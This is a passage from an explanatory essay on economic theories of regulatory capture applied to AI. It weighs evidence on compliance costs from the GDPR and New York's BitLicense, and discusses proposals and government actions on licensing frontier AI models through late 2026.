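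Yandle's account also covers the form that rules take. Regulators want to limit their own burdens, including the risk of mistakes, the work of enforcement and the displeasure of legislators. A simple, uniform rule leaves less room for mistakes and is easier to enforce, even if it is expensive for everyone else. One of his examples is the requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. A target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for less money. He also mentions a much older technical standard, Magna Carta's requirement that all cloth woven in the realm have the dimensions that London's weavers used.

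Yandle himself applied the idea to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Altman had also signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle thought this made Altman a Baptist, possibly a sincere one, and a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps write the standards gets a head start on others that must meet them. He also distrusted regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside officials and advisers, because companies could use them to learn what their rivals were developing.

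R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them undoubtedly sincere, and the established developers as the bootleggers. It argues that the developers are motivated by competition. Quality-adjusted prices for generative models had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and the technical lead had passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. Firms under that much pressure might well want the state to slow their rivals down, though this is evidence only of a motive.

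A harder problem is that the scheme fits almost anything. Most safety laws have had both sincere supporters and people who profited from them. The scheme fits opponents of regulation equally well, since a developer that would profit from having no rules can side with people who dislike regulation on principle. R Street's own alternative, private governance by standards bodies and insurers, would bring business to the insurers.

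Stigler analysed the oil quotas by looking for the feature that their stated purpose did not require, and the same method can be applied to AI safety laws. People who campaign against dangerous models have no obvious reason to want an exemption for models already on sale, but the companies selling them do. If a safety law contains such an exemption and the campaigners never asked for it, the bootleggers are a plausible explanation.

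### What the regulator knows

In Peltzman's model, the politician knows how much profit each price will bring. Officials usually know less about an industry than its firms do, and *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) builds a theory of capture on that difference. The model has three parties: a monopoly firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress reimburses the firm's costs and pays its managers for the effort of keeping them down. An efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient, meet the easier cost target with less effort, and be paid for effort its managers didn't make.

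Suppose *e* units of effort cost the managers *e*²/2, and the efficient technology saves two units of effort. If Congress wants 10 units of effort from an inefficient firm, it must pay 50. An efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient also receives 50, but it needs only 8 units of effort, which cost 32. It gains 18, and Congress has to let it keep that gain unless Congress learns that the firm is efficient.

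The agency sometimes finds out which technology the firm has. It can't forge evidence, but it can say that it found nothing, and the firm would give up to 18 for that answer. In the working paper behind the article, Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that cash bribes are uncommon. Officials may instead hope for a job with the firm or its lawyers, value their friends in the industry, or simply want it not to criticise them in public. Such favours are an inefficient way of paying. If the firm has to spend $1.50 to give an official something worth $1, then 18 buys only 12 worth of favours. Congress can secure an honest report by offering the agency at least as much:

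reward ≥ firm's gain / (1 + λ)

where λ is the extra cost of each dollar's worth of favours, here 0.5.

Congress can also make the secret less valuable. If it asks an inefficient firm for only 6 units of effort, the efficient firm's gain from pretending falls from 18 to 10, and the necessary reward falls from 12 to about 6.7. But an inefficient firm then does less to reduce its costs, and prices are higher. In the main version of the model, Congress uses both remedies and no official ever takes a favour. The threat of capture still harms the public through weaker incentives and higher prices, so an agency's clean record doesn't prove that there was no danger of capture.

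Capture grows with the information gap in the sense that the firm will pay more for the agency's silence when Congress loses more by being uninformed. The agency's only discretion is to conceal information, so it has nothing to offer a group that wants Congress to know the truth, and such a group has no influence over it. Customers are one such group, because they get more output at lower prices when Congress is informed.

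Environmentalists, by contrast, gain when an ill-informed Congress settles for less output, if production causes pollution. Laffont and Tirole call them and the firm "objective accomplices". Better organisation among environmentalists can even increase the firm's profit if Congress can't do without its product, but it may hurt the firm if Congress can shut it down. The efforts of the firm and the environmentalists reinforce each other, whereas in Becker's model pressure from one side works against pressure from the other.

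An AI company probably has more reason to hide what its model can do than what it cost to build, so the theory, which is about hidden costs, applies only by analogy. Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. That access makes evaluators more likely to learn something damaging, which helps the public if they report it. But it also gives them the chance to sell their silence, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same company has a reason to keep quiet. The remedy in the theory is for the government to reward evaluators for honest reporting.

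Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that Congress tries to maximise social welfare, which they themselves call an oversimplification. All the capture therefore takes place inside the agency. The model does not cover many of the accusations about AI, which concern the writing of statutes before any agency exists.

### How regulation begins and ends

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American politicians dismantled much of the price and entry regulation that Stigler had studied. This is a problem for his theory, because industries that acquire regulation for profit should not lose it easily. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader, told Peltzman's committee to abandon its transport reforms. By 1975 Ford was president, and he made the same reforms his economic advisers' highest priority. Peltzman recalls in ProMarket that within five years everything on the committee's list had become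 law and the lobby of truckers and Teamsters had largely disintegrated.

In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) tried to reconcile these events with the theory by arguing that regulation ends when it no longer yields enough to be worth defending. His clearest case was airlines, where regulation earned the companies and their employees about 10 per cent of revenue until the late 1960s. But airlines could not compete on fares, so they added flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s. By 1978 the companies had little left to protect. Railways went bankrupt under regulation and then supported its removal. Banks wanted interest-rate ceilings lifted once savers began moving money to unregulated rivals that paid more.

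Brookings reports that two industries did not fit Peltzman's account. Unionised truck workers earned a premium of more than 30 per cent from regulation, and it was still growing when Congress deregulated trucking. In long-distance telephony, microwave links made competition practical and regulators let competitors in, as the public-interest theory would recommend. Roger Noll and Michael Levine, the economists who discussed the paper, also doubted some of the other cases. They argued that railways had been losing money for years before deregulation, so the losses do not explain its timing, and that the rewards of regulation had been rising, not falling, in airlines and telephones. If they are right about airlines, Peltzman's best case is a counterexample.

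Peltzman later accepted that industries often resist new rules. In a 2022 essay quoted by Conversable Economist, he wrote that industry had also put up significant resistance to deregulation. He said in ProMarket that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation starts and stops. His partial explanation is that organised groups spend years learning to work with existing institutions, and any large change makes that knowledge obsolete. Even railways and shippers, who stood to gain from the 1971 plan, did not lobby for it. This suggests that AI companies would resist the first serious rules and then become skilled at shaping them.

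### An objection from inside government

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, rejects Stigler's general claim, calling it "a kind of fairy tale" in ProMarket. One of his counterexamples is the 2014 rule that made rear-view cameras compulsory in new cars. Car makers strenuously opposed it, and the government expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Another is the 2015 rule on greenhouse gases from power plants, which many electricity companies fought. Sunstein says officials issued such rules because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs, and that when industries did make threats or promises, they were usually trying to prevent regulation.

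A participant chose these cases and has some reason to think well of the process. They are enough to refute a universal law, but not to establish how often industry prevails. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, agrees with Sunstein that industry loses far more often than Stigler supposed. He attributes this to other organised groups, which can now mobilise much more easily. That explanation is consistent with Stigler's account of how politics works, but not with his view of who wins.

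Sunstein also allows that industry can influence officials through their beliefs, which depend on the information they receive and on whom they trust. He uses the term "epistemic capture" for cases in which officials come to believe something false, or only part of the truth, without any threat or promise. This may be the most relevant form of capture for AI, where R Street notes that lawmakers must rely on the companies' expertise. It is also very hard to prove, because an official who has heard only from developers can be as sincere as one who has weighed all the evidence, and may reach the same conclusion.

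### Regulators compared with courts

The economist Andrei Shleifer and his co-authors ask what would control business if regulators did not. Competition fails to prevent some harms, and although injured people can sue, a large company can hire better lawyers and outlast them. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Shleifer argues that regulation has historically been an efficient response to such failures more often than not. This enforcement theory of regulation implies that some capture is not enough to condemn an agency, because rich defendants can subvert courts too.

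Shleifer does not deny that capture occurs, but he adds that politicians sometimes initiate it by imposing a burdensome rule and then collecting favours from firms that want relief. An industry that pays for an exemption may never have wanted the rule. He also thinks that ideology, ignorance and narrow official incentives cause many bad policies that people blame on capture. For example, a drug regulator suffers more if a vaccine kills two people than if delaying it lets thousands fall ill.

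Thomas and Thomas (2022), in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, reply that the comparison does not favour regulation in general. Bias and subversion threaten both courts and agencies, so the better choice depends on how a particular institution works and what problem it faces. That seems right, and it bears on Sacks's proposal to discipline AI developers through product liability instead of government approval. A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. Liability may work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it would do much less about a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the developer's assets.

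### Predictions for a technology with few producers

When an industry has few producers, they can organise more easily, and knowledge of the technology is concentrated among them. The models give these two facts different weight, and each model could be wrong about AI.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | Producers organise easily and seek control over entry | Leading producers oppose licences that would protect them |
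| Peltzman, 1976 | Producers get some protection and accept some duties in return; politicians gain less from regulating if rivalry already holds prices down | Lasting rules that give one side everything, although both sides have political weight |
| Becker | Protective rules last longest where they waste little or correct a real market failure | Very wasteful rules survive although the losers are organised |
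| Yandle | Producers succeed when moral campaigners want the same rule, and the rule is simple and uniform | Protective rules pass as easily without any moral case |
| Laffont and Tirole | Producers reward overseers for concealing what they learn; lawmakers respond by paying for disclosure or reducing what is at stake | Overseers who depend on producers report bad news as readily as independent ones |
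| Sunstein | Officials adopt rules they believe in, and producers matter mainly as sources of information | Officials adopt rules they privately think harmful, under pressure from producers |
| Enforcement theory | Regulation replaces lawsuits where producers can overpower the people they injure | Producers subvert regulators at least as easily as courts |

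## Fixed compliance costs: evidence from earlier technology rules

A law can protect large companies without naming them, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for small ones. Such a cost doesn't always make a large developer richer, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when it does.

### Profiting from a higher cost

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described how a large firm can gain by making its rivals' business more expensive. This is cheaper than predatory pricing, in which the firm sells at a loss until its smaller rivals close, because the firm doesn't have to lose money first. It also works if the rivals stay open, because higher costs make them produce less, which leaves room for the large firm to raise its price. The methods they listed include exclusive contracts, advertising races and government regulation. They wrote that a compulsory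 product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

A large firm can gain even when its own costs rise, if its smaller rivals' costs rise more. For example, one American antitrust case concerned an industry-wide wage agreement. The agreement raised everyone's wages, but it cost the small firms more because they used more labour and fewer machines.

In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small ones accept it. Suppose a rule adds a fixed amount to the cost of every unit the small firms make. They cut production, and if the large firm keeps its own output unchanged, the price goes up:

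price rise = rivals' extra cost per unit × (1 − *s*)·*r* / ((1 − *s*)·*r* + *d*)

Here *s* is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the small firms expand by *r* per cent and customers cut their purchases by *d* per cent. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

If *s* = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *d* = 1, the fraction is one half, so a rule that costs the small firms $10 a unit raises the price by $5. The large firm profits as long as the rule costs it less than $5 a unit. If customers give up the product more readily, with *d* = 3, the price rises by only $2.50.

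Customers usually lose from this, but Salop and Scheffman allow for an exception when the rule also makes the product more attractive. The extra demand then has to be weighed against the higher price. A testing law that gave people good reason to trust AI products might make them more attractive.

### A $10 million rule

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 10 per cent for a company with sales of $100 million. Both companies are $10 million poorer, but serving one more customer costs each what it did before, so the fixed cost alone gives neither a new reason to change its price. Critics of regulation often compare only the shares of revenue.

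The formula above doesn't apply to fixed costs, because it concerns costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs of that kind. In the model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a fixed cost common to everyone cancels out unless it is large enough to change who takes part. The large company therefore benefits from such a cost only if the small one leaves the market or never enters it.

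Suppose the small company earned $8 million a year before the law. The law turns that into a loss of $2 million, so the company closes, and customers who spent $100 million a year there have to go elsewhere. If the large company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it must gain $25 million of that business to recover its own $10 million compliance cost.

| What the small companies do | Extra sales for the large company | Extra profit | Net result after the $10 million cost |
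|---|---|---|---|
| One stays in business | $0 | $0 | −$10 million |
| One closes, and the large company gets a fifth of its sales | $20 million | $8 million | −$2 million |
| One closes, and the large company gets all of its sales | $100 million | $40 million | +$30 million |
| Ten close, and the large company gets a fifth of their sales | $200 million | $80 million | +$70 million |

If five equally large companies shared the departing customers, each would get a fifth of them. In such a market, the exit of one small rival would be worth less than $10 million to each company, so they would gain only if the law removed several.

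A company with $10 billion in sales can also recover a fixed compliance cost of $10 million by raising its prices 0.1 per cent, if no customers leave. Researchers would struggle to detect such a small increase. They would also miss the companies that never started because investors expected profits of only $8 million before the compliance cost.

### The GDPR and the companies behind websites

The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU, and requires them to limit the personal data they process, have a legal basis for processing it, such as consent, and let people see and delete their data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.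 For any company with revenue below €500 million the maximum is €20 million, so a firm with sales of €10 million could in principle be fined twice its annual revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They loaded the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5.

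The market also became more concentrated. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. It rose 17 per cent overall, from 146 to 171, and it rose 25 per cent in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among suppliers not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell.

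Fixed costs probably don't explain such a sudden change. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, and it came from websites dropping suppliers, not from suppliers going out of business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large suppliers because they have better products or seem less of a legal risk. A website can share liability for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so choosing a well-known supplier offers some reassurance. A hospital choosing an AI model under a strict liability law might favour a large developer for the same reason, and that developer would gain even if compliance cost its small rivals nothing.

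The effect was also short-lived. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Websites may have relaxed when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators fined no one in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million. The study has no data on prices. It also has only one observation from before the deadline and no control group, so its later figures mix the effect of the law with the growth of the industry.

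Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it, so they could adjust for earlier trends. They found smaller changes. Google's share of the whole market rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7 per cent. Its share rose by 1.4 points in visitor statistics, from 39.4 per cent, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players.

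In one study, the concentration index rose by only 1.7 per cent, a tenth of the increase Johnson and colleagues reported. The percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because the two studies measured shares differently and started from very different levels. In points, the index rose by 16 in one study and 25 in the other.

Peukert and colleagues are cautious about attributing the changes to the GDPR, but one of their checks supports doing so. They found no significant change on piracy websites, which have little reason to obey a privacy law. They also found that the number of websites using Google's services fell by about 2.4 per cent. Google had a larger share of a smaller market, so market shares alone don't show whether it ended up richer or poorer.

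*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers affected by the law with a control group up to the end of 2019. The average number of trackers, the tools that follow visitors around the web, rose from 16.6 to 22.8 among the affected publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. The affected publishers added about four fewer trackers each, on average, which suggests that the law had a lasting effect that general growth in tracking had hidden. However, the control group started so much lower that it may just have been catching up.

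Yang's *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (2025) found that the GDPR made social media markets less concentrated up to 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies, and that the effect then faded. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among social media tools on websites was 3.8 per cent higher after a week and 3.6 per cent lower by December.

### The missing apps

The most alarming estimates are for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 per cent.

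The apps that disappeared had accounted for about 3.3 per cent of use, so few people can have missed them. The apps that developers never launched were probably a greater loss, because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

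Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical level, and the researchers believe it then carried out its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after the deadline.

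Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing didn't fit, but they don't discuss the clear-out. They also couldn't find apps that the law hadn't affected. Within a year, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers had gone, compared with between 38 and 50 per cent in each of six countries outside the EU. Their best evidence that the law had an effect is that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear in the first quarter. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven also reported withdrawing an app because of the new requirements and costs.

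The Oxford criticism seriously weakens the estimate for apps that disappeared. It weakens the estimate for new apps less, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But that decline began before the GDPR took effect, so either developers were preparing for it or something else was discouraging them. The study also counts apps, not companies. A large developer can withdraw ten apps while a small one survives with one, so the totals can't be used to tell whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

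### Costs by size of firm

Company accounts give more direct evidence about who bears the cost. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that the GDPR reduced the profits of companies operating in the EU by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent, which suggests most of the fall in profits came from higher costs. According to Tech Monitor, the economists Frey and Presidente found that profits fell by 4.6 per cent at large IT firms and by about 12 per cent at small ones.

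*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a much lower estimate, a fall of 2.1 per cent for technology firms, from a 2024 paper by Frey and Presidente. It also cites Demirer and colleagues, who found that companies stored 26 per cent less data but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because data is a small share of most companies' spending. The review describes the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding, which seems fair given how much the estimates of its size vary.

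Large companies pay more for compliance than small ones, so the cost is not purely fixed. Survey figures in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* put the typical cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. For the two invented developers, with sales of $100 million and $10 billion, that would be 1.7 and 0.7 per cent of revenue. The smaller developer's share would still be about two and a half times the larger one's, but if the cost were purely fixed it would be a hundred times.

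The GDPR also brought customers to some businesses. Johnson and colleagues found that in its first week websites cut back on every kind of supplier except providers of privacy-compliance tools, such as consent pop-ups. By December, use of those providers had more than doubled, although only from about two per hundred websites to four. That small market also became much more concentrated, but the previous leader, TrustArc, doesn't seem to have benefited. In the few cases where a website had used both TrustArc and a competitor and then dropped one, it always dropped TrustArc. Laws requiring independent audits of AI models would similarly create customers for auditors, who would then have a reason to support strict laws.

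### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015 New York's financial regulator began to require a licence, known as the BitLicense, from companies that store, exchange or transmit cryptocurrency for people in the state. Applicants needed a compliance officer, a cybersecurity programme, checks against money laundering and enough capital to satisfy the regulator. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of applying at about $100,000.

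Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. By the end of 2017 the regulator had issued only four BitLicenses. The first went to Circle, a payments company that had criticised the initial draft of the rules and warned that it might have to block customers in New York.

Critics of AI licensing expect this pattern, but the evidence is much thinner than for the GDPR. Kraken was a substantial company, so its departure doesn't show that only small firms found the licence too expensive. The BitLicense also imposed both a compliance cost and a long wait for permission, and a count of departures can't separate their effects. Customers may have needed protection from some of the companies that left. In 2020 the regulator made entry easier with a conditional licence for newcomers that work with a company it has already approved. PayPal, which was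 far larger than most cryptocurrency companies, was the first to use it.

### Laws that incumbents opposed

Large technology companies didn't ask for the GDPR. After the European Commission proposed it in 2012, members of the European Parliament put forward almost 4,000 amendments. The website LobbyPlag showed that some members had copied passages from papers by lobbyists for companies such as Amazon and eBay, and many of those passages would have weakened the law.

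Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects would give the wrong answer here, because a rule can favour incumbents that tried to stop it. Google's market share rose, so by his reasoning the law was meant to help companies like Google, but the lobbying record makes that very hard to believe. Because of that record, the case also fails the strict standard of proof for capture, which requires the industry to have acted to bring about the result.

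Incumbents may also come to favor regulation once they have paid to comply. In March 2019, less than a year after enforcement of the GDPR began, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the Washington Post for other countries to adopt similar rules. Facebook had already borne much of the cost of complying, and Zuckerberg may have wanted competitors that operated only outside Europe to bear it too. He may equally have wanted to avoid a different privacy law in every country. Either motive fits Peltzman's observation that industries resist new regulation and then learn to live with it.

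The public also benefited from the law. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from roughly 50 to 44 per cent, although part of the decline had begun earlier. In a review quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, Garrett Johnson wrote that the research had "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms", along with some objective improvements in privacy. Whether those improvements were worth the cost depends on how much people value privacy, which market shares can't measure.

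*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for particular technologies entrench incumbents, and that courts should apply general legal principles to AI instead. The GDPR complicates this argument because it shows that a general law can also impose fixed costs. It covers almost every kind of personal data, including paper files, yet it seems to have improved Google's position relative to its competitors.

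### What AI laws cost

Estimates for AI laws are far weaker than those for the GDPR. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asserts that many approaches to AI regulation burden small firms more, because they must hire consultants or build a compliance team from scratch, but it gives no figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Koh and colleagues that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system.

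A study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, and paid for by the European Commission, which was proposing the law, estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on setting up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year on maintaining it. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, presented the top of that range plus a year's maintenance, about €400,000, as the possible cost to a small business with one high-risk AI system. The resulting dispute was mainly about how many companies would have to pay this much. Researchers at CEPS objected that many companies already had such a quality-management system and that most AI products wouldn't count as high-risk.

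These are forecasts, not measurements of what companies have spent. They also concern high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, so they provide little evidence about the cost of regulating frontier models.

Lawmakers can spare small companies most of these costs by exempting them, as several AI laws do. An exemption reverses the result of the $10 million example, at least until the small developer grows too large to qualify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the approach of India's data protection law, which reserves the heaviest duties for the most significant processors of data. But it warns that the government, which chooses those processors, might use that power for other purposes.

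Paperwork is unlikely to decide who builds frontier models, because the computing alone costs so much. Delay could matter more. A developer that spends $50 million a month on staff and computers would spend $150 million during a three-month wait for approval, fifteen times the annual cost in the example. A large company can cover that from sales of its existing models, but a newcomer with nothing to sell has to raise it from investors.

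## Licensing: who may build a frontier model

A licensing office can delay newcomers or reject them. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek this control over entry. If he was right, the leading AI developers should want a licence that they can obtain but later rivals can't.

### Airlines and truckers

In the 33 years before Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board licensed smaller airlines for local routes but admitted no new trunk lines, the airlines that fly the main routes between large cities. Defenders of the policy could at least argue that a few large airlines would be cheaper to run, or safer, than many small ones. Stigler found the history of trucking more striking because he thought nobody could respectably make that argument for it.

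The Interstate Commerce Commission licensed trucking companies that crossed state lines. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell 24 per cent, from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. Over the same fifteen years applicants filed about 43,000 requests for new certificates, and by the mid-1960s they were filing more than 5,000 a year.

These numbers don't prove that refusals caused the decline. Some carriers must have merged or failed, and some applicants were probably existing carriers that wanted extra routes. About 7 per cent of the carriers counted were bus companies. Stigler called the decline steady, but it had stopped by about 1960, and in 1967 there were 16,003 carriers. Still, a fast-growing industry with thousands of applicants a year would normally gain firms, and the need for a certificate is the most likely reason that trucking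 didn't.

### How a licence favours the firms already there

Congress began licensing interstate trucking companies in 1935. Under a grandfather clause, a company could claim a certificate by proving that it was already operating on 1 June of that year. A company that started later had to prove that the public needed its service, which was much harder because existing carriers could reply that they already served the public. By 1937 the Interstate Commerce Commission had received 83,107 claims under the grandfather clause and only 3,921 other applications. Certificates became more valuable as they became harder for newcomers to get, which gave the holders a reason to defend the system.

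The grandfather clause did not protect every existing trucker. By 1944 truckers had filed 89,511 claims under it, but by Stigler's estimate only about 27,000 approvals of any kind were in force. Even if all of those had gone to grandfather claimants, more than two-thirds of the claims had not led to a lasting certificate. An owner-driver with one truck and no account books would have had trouble proving where he drove in the spring of 1935.

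The effect of a grandfather clause in AI licensing would depend on what the licence covered. Developers replace their models so often that an exemption for models already on sale would soon lose most of its value. A clause that automatically licensed existing developers to build future models would be worth far more, and would resemble the one in trucking.

A licensing law can also protect incumbents without a grandfather clause, because it gives officials discretion. Legislators can't list in advance everything that would make an applicant acceptable, so they write a broad phrase such as "public convenience and necessity" and let officials decide how much evidence satisfies it. Like Shleifer's drug regulator, these officials have more to fear from approving a dangerous product than from delaying a company until its money runs out, so it is safer for them to ask for one more study. Established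 companies, which know the technology best, can always suggest another, and a newcomer may fail without officials ever refusing its application.

The effect of government review before a model's release depends heavily on what happens when officials do not act. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release anyway, so an understaffed center would let untested models through. Under a licence, an understaffed office would instead delay every applicant, and those with the least money would suffer most. Congress could therefore weaken the framework, or turn a licence into a barrier to entry, by underfunding the office that runs it.

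### Who proposed licences for AI

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman suggested licensing only AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. IBM's representative at the same hearing preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Microsoft supported licensing later that month. Its president, Brad Smith, compared the idea to a driving licence in remarks quoted by Reason: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license." Microsoft's plan also covered the data centres that run the most capable models, and the company was already one of the largest operators of data centres.

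The comparison with driving licences leaves out competition, the feature of licensing that worried Stigler. A new licence to sell AI models admits a competitor, so existing licence holders have a reason to keep applicants out. Existing drivers have nothing to gain by keeping learners off the road, because issuing a driving licence to one person doesn't make anyone else's less valuable.

The most detailed early design, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came from a group that included employees of the companies it would cover. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. The options for enforcing compliance were licences or a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. Developers might need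 a licence to deploy a model, meaning to release it for use, and potentially to develop one as well.

The proposed minimum standards would have developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards based on the results, and monitor it after release. If the results were bad enough, the developer would not release the model.

Three of the paper's six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although a note on the first page says their views should not be taken as their employers'. The paper acknowledges regulatory capture and a smaller number of developers as possible drawbacks of its proposals. It defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and admits that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation. This matters for capture because a vague definition would let officials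 decide who needs a licence as well as who gets one.

Like companies, the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recommended licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers would have to prove that a system is suitable for release, and independent auditors would be able to prohibit a release. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so in Yandle's terms it is a Baptist. Support from such groups makes it harder to tell whose wishes a licensing law would reflect.

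### Where governments stood in late 2026

No developer needed a licence to train a frontier model in the United States, Britain or Australia in December 2026. China came closest to requiring one. Since 2023 its regulators have made companies submit generative AI services for a security assessment and registration before offering them to the public. This works much like a licence to release, although it is aimed largely at controlling content and covers many services far less capable than frontier models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission and manage serious risks, but they don't need its permission.

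In the United States, the states legislated first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government had no licensing law, but for a few weeks it acted as if it did. Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The administration lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

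Those restrictions are hard to describe as regulation the industry acquired, since they fell on two of its leaders. But they gave officials even more discretion than a licensing statute would. There was no published test for a company to meet, and a small developer with no White House contacts might have found the same restriction much harder to negotiate away.

Senate negotiators were working on a more formal power in September, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong the power would be.

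British officials had no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The government's AI Security Institute tests models only when developers cooperate, so it has no guarantee of access before release.

Australia's plan sounds the most like a licence. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them as maintaining security controls, managing serious risks from their models, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents quickly, publishing their safety frameworks and keeping up with the standards as they change. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce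 mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties.

Under the announcement, companies would not have to wait for permission, so these are conditions of doing business, enforced afterwards. That could change, because the government had not published a bill, set a date for one or estimated compliance costs. A parliamentary committee had already suggested something closer to entry control. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. In its later report, summarised in Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee again called for conditions on training, while supporting the growth of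 training facilities in the country.

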